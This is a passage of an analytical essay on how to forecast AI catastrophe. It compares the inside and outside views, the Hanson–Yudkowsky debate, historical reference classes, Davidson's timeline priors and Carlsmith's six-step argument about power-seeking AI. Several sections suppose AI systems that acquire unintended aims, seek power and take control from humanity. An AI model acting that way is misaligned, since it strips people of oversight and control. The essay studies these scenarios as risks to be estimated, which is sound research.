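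Kokotajlo mainly objects that people trust the looser methods because of evidence for the strict one. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" might have a dataset, as Tom Davidson did when he estimated AI timelines from four reference classes, or might just find the idea weird. The experiments on planning give some support for using a dataset, but none for relying on a feeling of weirdness. Correcting for bias has the same problem. Someone who adds ten years to a forecast because their friends seem excitable has chosen the ten years by intuition, and has probably not looked for biases that point the other way. Kokotajlo guesses, without having counted, that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he hears involve a reference class.

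Kokotajlo also recalls someone insisting that forecasts of an AI takeoff, a rapid rise in AI's abilities, must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had already been many takeoffs.

Kokotajlo recommends dropping the phrases "inside view" and "outside view" and naming the method instead. Some readers disagreed. One had kept using the terms because the methods called "outside view" look for patterns while those called "inside view" look for mechanisms, and it is useful to know which an argument does. Kokotajlo grants that the methods under each term have something in common but doubts that this shows which forecasts to trust. He seems right, because the success of an argument from patterns about metro lines does not make a different argument from patterns reliable.

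### Reference class tennis

Two people can both forecast from past cases and reach opposite conclusions, so clearer terms would not end the disagreement. A commenter on the internet forum LessWrong once argued that belief in an AI-driven transformation belongs with all other beliefs that a new world is coming, good or evil. Such beliefs have supposedly come true 0% of the time, so this outside view implies that little will change.

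The economist Robin Hanson also looked to history and saw steady growth interrupted by rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. If the pattern holds, another jump may already be due and will be well overdue in a century. The jump would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double in a week to a month. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, sets the two forecasts side by side and calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis".

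Both forecasts are outside views, but they hold different things constant. The commenter assumes that prophecies will keep failing at the same rate, and Hanson assumes that growth will keep jumping at similar intervals. The same choice comes up in forecasts of AI systems. Someone who expects next year's systems to be about as capable as this year's is relying on the past, and so is someone who expects their abilities to keep doubling. The two forecasts move further apart every year. Forecasts that have already resolved can show which assumption did better over a few years, but not how long it will keep working.

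Yudkowsky's earlier post *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) presents the problem as a dialogue. Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and doesn't relight. Plato replies that if people may argue about the reference class, every software manager will claim that their own late project belongs with the ones that finished on time. Plato has a point, but forbidding such arguments leaves two people who each find their own choice obvious with no way to continue the discussion. The opponent would rather argue about causes, because claims about causes can eventually be tested. The dialogue ends with Plato's reply that two people who agree about causes may both be wrong.

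### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, have had the longest argument about which method suits AI. It began on a mailing list, where Yudkowsky claimed in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. He argued that an outside view needs nearly interchangeable cases, such as earlier curriculum teams. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people tend to choose their analogies once they know what they want to conclude.

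Hanson still suggested a reference class: events that somebody predicted while saying that nothing like them had ever happened. One could count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what this would show before he proposed it, and asked why he shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N, as both of Hanson's do. Hanson (2005), in his reply under the same title, pointed out that Kahneman sets no such strict standard and warns that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have useful comparisons. Hanson thinks inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them, much as simple linear models often beat expert intuition.

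Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). By then, according to Hanson, they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that long-term trends were only weak evidence about the future. He thought they mainly disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

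Hanson started from the premise that all reasoning about new things uses *abstractions*, descriptions that keep some details and ignore others. A hammer's weight and hardness matter if someone might throw it, and its length and conductivity matter in a lightning storm, so no description is the fundamental one for every purpose. He argued that the arrival of AI will differ in its details from everything before it, but a good abstraction can still cover both. Yudkowsky replied that deciding which things belong together already depends on beliefs about causes. He thought that to put brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

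Hanson's next premise was that abstractions should be tested before anyone relies on them. He took his from the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had applied to different cases over decades, while Yudkowsky had largely developed his own. MinibearRex (2012) summarizes the rule in Hanson's *Test Near, Apply Far* as a warning against using abstractions that apply only to distant things. They should also work on things that are here, or at least nearby.

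Yudkowsky answered with the example of the origin of life. An observer who knew the entire history of the universe up to the first molecule that copied itself would have found no precedent for what followed, and no tested abstraction from which to predict animals such as squirrels. The example shows that a break can come without a precedent, but not that reasoning about causes would have done any better at predicting it, and Yudkowsky admits that he might not have foreseen it either.

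His central premise was that a trend holds only while its causes do. He divided problems into three kinds. Some can be calculated, such as the path of a moon rocket, because engineers understand every part. For tasks that resemble earlier ones, planners should use the outside view. For something new, produced by new causes, he recommended a "weak inside view", which means picturing how the causes work and drawing only rough conclusions. Even those should be drawn only where the arguments are heavily one-sided. His example was Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, which human engineers produced. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, he argued, progress ought to speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much.

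AI that improves itself would also add a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compared this to an investor with a bond that pays $10 a year. If she spends the interest, her total receipts grow linearly. If she buys more bonds with it, they grow exponentially. The equation changes from y = mt to dy/dt = my, which has the solution y = e^(mt) if y starts at 1. People have used their brains to improve technology but have not used that technology to redesign their brains, whereas an AI could redesign the system that does its thinking. Yudkowsky thought these equations were too simple to describe such an AI, but he expected its improvements either to stop soon or to build on each other and cause runaway growth. Steady progress in between would require the returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

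Hanson replied that earlier growth had also opened up new ways to grow, so the question was still how similar those cases were. The bond example rather helps his case, because economists have long studied compound growth. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had shown the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never came close to taking over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which a small group can't supply however good its ideas. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought Engelbart failed where human brains had succeeded partly because the team's output did little to improve the team itself.

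Yudkowsky's argument supports the claim that AI will break the trend more strongly than the claim that it will break it upwards. One of his examples of a self-improving program, EURISKO, rewrote some of its own rules of thumb, got a little better and then stalled. Whether a system stalls or keeps improving faster and faster depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next, and he had no measurement of that.

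Hanson's position also depends on more than the growth record. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before. If he also thought a sudden takeover less than 1% likely, he must have put its chance below about 4% even in a world where the series broke. This is rough, because neither figure came with a deadline. He can't get that number from the growth record, because it concerns what happens once the record stops being a guide. It has to come from something like his account of the thousands of small insights, which is a theory of how innovation works. Even if economists have tested that theory, as he would say, nobody has tested it on machines that do research. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post, Hanson himself notes that the reliability of abstract reasoning varies with context in complicated ways.

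Yudkowsky wondered what had happened in past cases where a trend pointed one way and reasoning about a change in its causes pointed the other. He couldn't think of a historical example, and the debate hasn't supplied much of one since. Hanson's summary gave two routes to machine intelligence, hand-coding and the emulation of human brains. Developers of today's leading systems took neither route and instead train them on large amounts of data.

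### What a weighting rule would need

Few people want to use only one of the two views. The paper that Hanson quoted to Yudkowsky calls for the "optimal use" of both, which leaves open how much weight each should get.

Kahneman and Tversky did have an answer for ordinary projects. As Flyvbjerg describes it, forecasters should move their best guess towards the average of the reference class and widen their range of uncertainty towards that of the class. In its simplest form,

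forecast = A + w × (B − A)

where A is the class average, B is the forecaster's own estimate and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight should be high if such estimates have tracked the outcomes closely in the past, and low if they haven't. Take the curriculum team, with a class average of 8.5 years for teams that finished and an inside estimate of 2 years. If earlier estimates had deserved a weight of 0.2, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the forecast would have been 8.5 − 1.3, or 7.2 years.

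For AI, a forecaster would need an agreed reference class to supply the outside-view estimate, A. The weight would have to come from a record of how often people were right when they reasoned from causes about something unprecedented, including all the forgotten predictions that came to nothing. Hanson's class of "nothing like this has happened before" predictions would be a start, but in that exchange he only proposed collecting the data. Yudkowsky's objection would still apply, since there is no ready-made list and whoever compiled one would remember the cases that suited them. Researchers could reduce the problem by fixing the rules for inclusion before looking at any cases and giving the work to people with no stake in the answer.

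Yudkowsky's division of problems into three kinds helps people choose between the inside and outside views but not combine them. To apply it, they must first decide whether AI really is a new kind of thing, which is what he and Hanson were arguing about. A reader of *The Outside View’s Domain* suggested splitting the question instead, using the outside view for how quickly a small team will make progress and relying on it less for how powerful AI could become. That seems sensible, but people would still have to choose how much weight to give each view on each part.

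The Plato of that dialogue offers a better rule, which is to trust detailed reasoning where it has a good record. Engineers earn trust because their bridges usually behave as they calculated. AI forecasters have not had the chance to build such a record for the outcomes that matter most. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under researchers' direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check its calibration. They add that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions about timelines and risk from the same data.

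Nobody in this debate has supplied a tested rule for weighting the inside and outside views, so people choose the weights by feel. Kokotajlo admits that he used to do this, and argues that the research on forecasting tournaments never recommended it. The choice of weights can greatly change the forecast. Suppose two people agree that the past suggests a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and that the detailed arguments, taken alone, suggest 40%. If one gives the arguments a weight of a half, the weighted average is 20%, the median for the concerned group at the end of the 2023 project. If the other gives them a weight of a twentieth, it is 2.1%, close to the forecast of the most worried sceptic. Real opponents seldom agree even on what the past suggests.

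## Which past cases AI should be compared with

Anyone who forecasts from past cases must first decide which ones count. Suppose a life insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old customer will die within ten years. The customer smokes, runs marathons and lives in Leeds. Smokers, marathon runners and people in Leeds die at different rates, and the insurer can't work out from those rates which group to use. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

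The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects nearly every theory of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those that define it as a frequency. The exceptions are theories that give no guidance about what to believe. He suggested that every probability is relative to a description. On this view, an insurance customer who smokes and runs marathons has one chance of dying as a smoker and another as a marathon runner, and neither is the real one. Hájek conceded that the insurer still doesn't know which number to act on. Doctors have the same trouble with individual patients. Devanesan (2023) points out in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that calling the probability a personal belief doesn't help them, because they still have to decide which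 facts should constrain that belief.

A common rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. An insurer, for example, might use 50-year-old smokers. This rule doesn't settle which class to use for AI, because the narrowest one, machines that can do most of what human minds do, has no past members. Every class large enough to estimate a frequency from leaves out something that one side thinks is decisive.

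### A more capable species

People who worry about AI often compare its arrival with that of humans. The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people now decide whether gorillas survive. The comparison would fit AI because it may become more intelligent than any existing species, with aims that conflict with theirs.

The comparison implies a high risk, though how high depends on which animals stand in for humanity. Most kinds of very large land animal alive 50,000 years ago had died out by 10,000 years ago, often soon after humans reached them, although palaeontologists still argue about how much the changing climate contributed. Most small mammals survived. The implied risk is therefore above 50% if humans are compared with mammoths, but very low if they are compared with mice. An estimate that ignores the effect of humans and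 uses only how long species usually last is lower still. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in a given century is about 0.01%.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) describes general intelligence as apparently the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it. It contrasts humans with horseshoe crabs, which have lasted 450 million years and survived four mass extinctions. The paper treats self-made danger as a "rapid and predictable" result of intelligence, and suggests that an artificial mind could become dangerous much faster than humans did. But humans are the only species in the class of generally intelligent species, and they have not gone extinct. The horseshoe crab is also a selective example, since most species that ever lived died out for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

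The main weakness of the species comparison is that people build AI and companies choose how to train it and whether to release it, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that hopeful and fearful visions of AI both treat it as "akin to a separate species". They describe AI as a tool that people can and should control.

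Defenders of the mammoth comparison answer that makers don't automatically control what they make. Developers train a system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so it might acquire aims they never intended, and competition could push them to release it anyway. The comparison therefore depends on the claim that AI systems will have aims of their own and enough freedom to pursue them.

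Africa lost a smaller share of its large animals than Australia or the Americas did. One common explanation is that African animals had lived beside humans and their ancestors for much longer and had adapted as human hunting improved. If so, the danger from a more capable species depends on how suddenly it arrives, and a slow rise in AI's abilities would give people more time to adapt. The lesson for AI then depends on how fast AI progresses, which Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle either.

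### Jumps in economic growth

People who expect AI to transform the economy often compare it with the Industrial Revolution, but they disagree about how fast the change would be. Hanson's series of growth jumps suggests a change within a few years, while steam power on its own suggests a much slower one. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine (cited in IMF 2025). Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to matter, and the full benefit required moving workers into factories.

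Hanson compares growth rates before and after each jump, while Crafts follows the spread of steam through one economy. Both use the historical record correctly, but it can't show whether AI will spread like steam or set off a jump in growth, as industry as a whole did.

Growth is also a poor predictor of catastrophe. Even the concerned participants in the 2023 project disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a good sign. Earlier jumps in growth left humanity larger and richer, but many foragers lost their land to farmers, and industrial empires later conquered much of the world. The number of catastrophes in this reference class therefore depends on which groups' losses a forecaster counts.

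*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) tries to cover both growth and danger by naming the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons as the closest parallels to AI. It expects societies to manage AI's ordinary effects, as they eventually did with printing and the internet, while they prepare separately for the extreme ones. That may be good policy, but the two comparisons give no way to judge how likely the extreme effects are.

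A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, raises a more basic doubt. When engines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that used their brains. If machines replace brains as well, it is hard to see what people would turn to next. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that most work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control, and points out that the Industrial Revolution also redefined nearly all work.

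Narayanan also recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show radiology growing for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists still do some identifiable task better than AI. A job may be more than a set of tasks. The example is a fair warning to forecasters who predict unemployment directly from test scores. It is less reassuring about AI that can also supervise other AI, because supervision is also mental work.

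### Electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. These are *general-purpose technologies*, which many industries can use and which lead to further inventions. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still change almost everything, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they reduce their thesis to the claim that a long chain of events separates an advance in AI from its effects on society, and that both benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. On this view, people have many chances to intervene, and the speed of technical progress matters less than it seems to.

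Narayanan divides the chain into four stages, each with its own limits on speed.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A model can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps | People need time to learn, and to use AI safely |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

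A good result at one stage may mean little at the next. AI can pass the bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Developers also can't learn how a product fails until people use it, which Narayanan gives as one reason self-driving cars took decades.

Factories show how slow adaptation can be. Inventors had a practical light bulb by 1879, and power stations opened soon afterwards, but electricity supplied only 5% of power in 1900, rising to 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*. The first electric factories kept the centralised layout of steam-powered ones, which wasted much of the advantage. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who blamed the delay on older plants that were for a long time unprofitable to replace. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong writes that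 productivity took off only after firms had invested in new layouts, skills and business models, nearly half a century after the dynamo.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is spreading in much the same way. Narayanan cites one estimate that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but another that it accounts for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. All these figures date from 2025 or earlier, so they describe only the beginning of adoption, and electricity would also have looked unimportant at that stage, in 1885.

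Unlike electricity, AI doesn't need new wiring, so a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this probably makes adoption slightly faster, but say that access was only one of the obstacles. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

Unlike a dynamo, AI might redesign the workplace around it by writing the new software, retraining the staff and planning the new layout. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, in regulation and institutions, and would still constrain a system that improved its own design. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

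Even if they are right about the pace, that doesn't show that AI is safe. In the guide they treat their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and accept that a reader could believe one without the other. The history of electricity supports the economic argument. The safety argument relies mainly on the claim that controlling AI systems doesn't require aligning them first and isn't particularly hard. Factory electrification is no evidence for that claim, because dynamos don't have aims of their own.

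*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show they will stay gradual or that AI will be continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They say they only want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who shares their view of causes. Such a weak claim is compatible with many outcomes, including a catastrophe.

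Electricity alone offers more than one reference class for AI. *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, by the economists Martin Baily, David Byrne and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the light bulb from the dynamo. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, while the dynamo had a longer effect because it led to one new use after another. The paper adds a third comparison, the microscope, which improved research. If AI is mainly like the dynamo, the slow rebuilding of factories for electric power is a useful guide, but if it is mainly like the microscope, its largest effects could begin in laboratories, long before most firms have reorganised.

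Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities to it. A person could therefore accept their forecast in full and still think a catastrophe 5% likely.

### Technology scares

Some sceptics compare AI with past scares such as Y2K. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that these programs would mistake 2000 for 1900 and bring down banks and power grids. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Technical experts are again warning of a disaster nobody has seen, so the comparison suggests that the AI disaster won't happen.

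It isn't clear that the Y2K warning was mistaken. If repairs prevented the failures, the warning was right. Italy and some other countries spent much less and also had little trouble, which suggests that the danger was exaggerated, though they may have benefited from software that others had repaired. Unlike AI, Y2K also had a known fault and a fixed deadline, so engineers could search for the fault and test their repairs. A sceptic might reply that the lack of a deadline weakens the AI warning, because there is no date by which it could be proved wrong.

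The larger difficulty is that people call a warning a "scare" only after it has turned out to be wrong, so scares have a 100% failure rate by definition. Warnings about asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer were correct, and nobody lists them as scares. A fair count would include every serious technical warning from some period, right or wrong. With AI, people have already predicted harms that didn't occur and missed ones that did. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which by their account did not happen, while most observers did not expect the psychological harm from chatbots that flatter their users.

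### Counting the years without AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, is an unusually careful attempt to forecast AI from several reference classes at once. Davidson asked when anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He deliberately ignored how capable AI had become and used only the inputs to AI research so far, the fact that they had not produced AGI, and the record of comparable projects. He forecast when AGI would arrive, not whether it would cause a catastrophe, but his report shows how many choices are needed to forecast from reference classes.

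Davidson started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the sunrise. If the sun has risen on every one of N days, and an observer knows nothing else, the chance that it rises tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson counted 64 years of failure to build AGI, from the founding of the field in 1956 to 2020. The rule then gives a 65/66 chance of failure in the next year, 66/67 in the year after that if the first also fails, and so on. Over the sixteen years to 2036 the fractions multiply to 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by then.

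The rule does badly when applied to the past. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Its estimates also depend on what counts as a trial. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

Davidson's solution was to take the chance of success on the first trial from reference classes. If that chance is 1/k, and n trials have already failed, then in the version he prefers the chance of success within the next m trials is

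m / (k + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2, with 1/k being the chance of success on the first trial. With k at 300, the formula gives a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials in months instead of years no longer matters much, because the first-trial chance shrinks as the number of trials grows. That first-trial chance comes from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
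|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

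The conjectures have the best data, but they resemble AGI the least. Davidson combined the classes using judgement rather than a formula, and chose a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. That range implies a probability of between 1.5% and 8.9% that AGI is developed by 2036.

The estimate changes more if trials aren't measured in time. When Davidson counted percentage increases in total research effort instead of years, his central estimate doubled from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in computing power raised it to 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so the years before 2036 would contain many more of these trials. His overall estimate, using weights he set by intuition, was about 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

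Davidson also asked what would happen if the count began in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work. The central estimate drops to 0.22%, because the count then includes seven thousand years of failure. But few people would think that a year of Bronze Age effort tells us as much as a year of modern research. When he weighted each year by economic growth, all the years before 1956 counted as 220 trials and the estimate rose to 2.7%. The estimate therefore depends on a theory of what produces inventions, even though the method was designed to ignore how AI works.

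A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the framework, called the framework useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at AGI is. Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of identical attempts. He tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades it gave annual chances of AGI within a factor of two of his own. That answers the worry about the mathematics fairly well. Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point, to be combined with evidence about what AI systems can do.

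### What survivors can see

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed another adjustment, based on the idea that more people ask when AGI will arrive as it gets closer. If their number keeps doubling, about half of everyone who ever asks will ask during the last doubling before it arrives, so anyone who asks today should suspect that it is near. The commenter likened this to the physicist Richard Gott's doomsday argument, which uses the moment at which someone happens to observe something to infer how long it will last. But the argument gives a different date depending on whether the person asking is treated as a typical AI forecaster, computer scientist or human being, so it also requires choosing a reference class for the forecaster.

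The historical record also has a simpler bias, because nobody could have recorded a past human extinction. Suppose the inhabitants of a thousand planets invent something with a 50% chance of killing them all, and those of another thousand invent something with a 0.1% chance. The inhabitants survive on about 500 planets in the first group and 999 in the second. Historians on every surviving planet find that no technology has ever wiped them out, so they can't tell from that finding which invention they had. The safer group has about twice as many surviving planets, but philosophers disagree about whether the historians should treat that as evidence that their own invention was the safer one.

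The fact that no technology has killed everyone is weak evidence about the next one, because nobody would be alive to consider the evidence if one had. This bias doesn't affect the history of electrification, because people would have survived to study it whether it happened quickly or slowly. People would also survive to study large disasters short of extinction. No new technology has accidentally killed a tenth of humanity, which is encouraging if small disasters usually come before large ones, but less so to someone who thinks an AI powerful enough to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone.

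The species comparison largely avoids this bias because people can study the bones of other species that died out. Few other records include extinctions, so this one is useful for estimating how often extinction follows an invasion, but it isn't evidence that AI resembles an invading species.

### Choosing the weights

Most people would give weight to more than one reference class. Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, agree on three reference classes and on how often each leads to catastrophe. All the numbers here are invented.

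| Reference class | Catastrophe rate | Ada's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 0.1% | 90% | 20% |
| Weapons that could destroy civilisation | 5% | 9% | 30% |
| More capable species | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 1.0% | 26.5% |

Ada and Ben accept the same record, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 25. Nearly half of Ada's forecast comes from the species comparison, although she gives it a weight of only 1%. If she moved another percentage point to it from the first class, her forecast would rise by half. Cutting the rate for ordinary technologies to a tenth of its value would hardly change her forecast.

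With these rates, and ignoring the middle reference class, someone who wants to reach 0.12%, the median sceptic's figure in the 2023 project, can give the species comparison a weight of at most one in 2,500. That takes a lot of confidence in a judgement about analogies. A sceptic could fairly object instead that 50% is too high, since mammoths might be somewhat relevant to AI even if a species that builds its own rival faces far less risk than mammoths did.

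Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who look for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, may end up with an inconsistent mixture. That is a good reason not to imagine a world halfway between the two, but Ada can still average across her comparisons, because she thinks that one is probably right and that another might be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale", so even a small weight on a very different outcome matters.

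Causal similarity is the most natural basis for choosing the weights, but judging it requires an inside view of how AI will work and what goals it will have. Factories electrified slowly because old plants were still worth running, so a forecaster can ask whether firms have similar reasons to keep their present staff and software. Large animals died out partly because people hunted them faster than they could breed, so the forecaster can ask whether AI would do anything similar to people. The answers should shift the weights.

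A record of successful prediction would be a more independent basis for choosing a comparison. An insurer with thousands of customers can test which classes predicted deaths best and use those. AI forecasters can test their comparisons only on smaller questions. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, and that Kokotajlo has conceded this. The result favours the electricity comparison for social change, but it gives no reason to expect slow technical progress and has little bearing on extinction.

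Years without a catastrophe also do little to show which comparison is right. Davidson adjusts the weights on his assumptions according to how likely each made the failures so far, and the same method works here. If the species comparison means a 50% risk spread evenly over a century, it implies a 93% chance of getting through the first ten years safely. The technology comparison implies about 99.99%. Someone who started with equal weights on the two would still have about 48% on the species comparison after ten years without a catastrophe.

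Forecasters can also report a range, here 0.1% to 50%, without choosing weights. Sarma and colleagues similarly want governments to plan for several plausible futures for the arrival of AGI instead of a single best estimate. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A range is enough whenever the decision is the same at both ends. If a safety measure is worth its cost at a risk of 0.1%, Ada and Ben can both support it. They would need to argue about weights only for measures that make sense at 26% but not at 1%, which probably include the most expensive ones.

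The range depends on which classes the forecaster includes. Leaving out the species comparison makes it 0.1% to 5%, and adding failed prophecies of a new world lowers the bottom to zero. Anyone who reports a range must still decide which comparisons are too far-fetched to include, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too.

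## How far to trust a long chain of reasoning

Many people who worry about AI start from what developers are likely to build and reason step by step to a catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, wrote a leading version of this argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides it into six premises about the years to 2070 and gives each a probability.

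The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

| Premise | Probability if the premises above it are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
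| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
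| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build systems that can plan and have strategic awareness, because these abilities seem useful for so many jobs, though collections of narrow programs might do those jobs instead. He is less sure how hard alignment will be. It looks very hard to him to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but it may be much easier to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and ordinary testing should catch many failures. He also sees a big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of human control over the world.

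His estimate was therefore about 5%, plus perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. It moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for every premise. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He also had doubts about the whole exercise, because very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it.

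Sceptics see the number of steps as a reason for doubt. In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues quote the sceptic Claire, who saw "many steps to get from (A) now to (Z) extinction" and thought many of them improbable. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) cite the blunter objection that the failure of any one step "would negate the apocalypse". They reply that AI already does harm and that even a benign system is dangerous in the wrong hands. Present harms are weak evidence about extinction, but the objection does not cover misuse, which could lead to disaster without any misaligned AI.

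A chain also magnifies small disagreements. If it has six equally likely steps, each needs a probability of a little over 76% to give the concerned group's final median of 20%, and about 33% to give the sceptics' 0.12%. The 2023 question differed from Carlsmith's, so this only illustrates the scale. A 2.35-fold difference at each step becomes a more than 160-fold difference at the end. If both groups learned that one of the steps had happened, their estimates would rise to about 26% and 0.37%, still 71-fold apart. This could be one reason nobody has found a single crux that removes much of the disagreement.

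### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people who think the risk is high object to Carlsmith's method because they expect it to underestimate the risk. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains why with an example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

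Arbital attributes the error to several habits. People judge the later stages by today's conditions, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook routes that skip a stage. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. A person who already doubts the conclusion will be tempted to list more. Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating probabilities "a doomed methodology."

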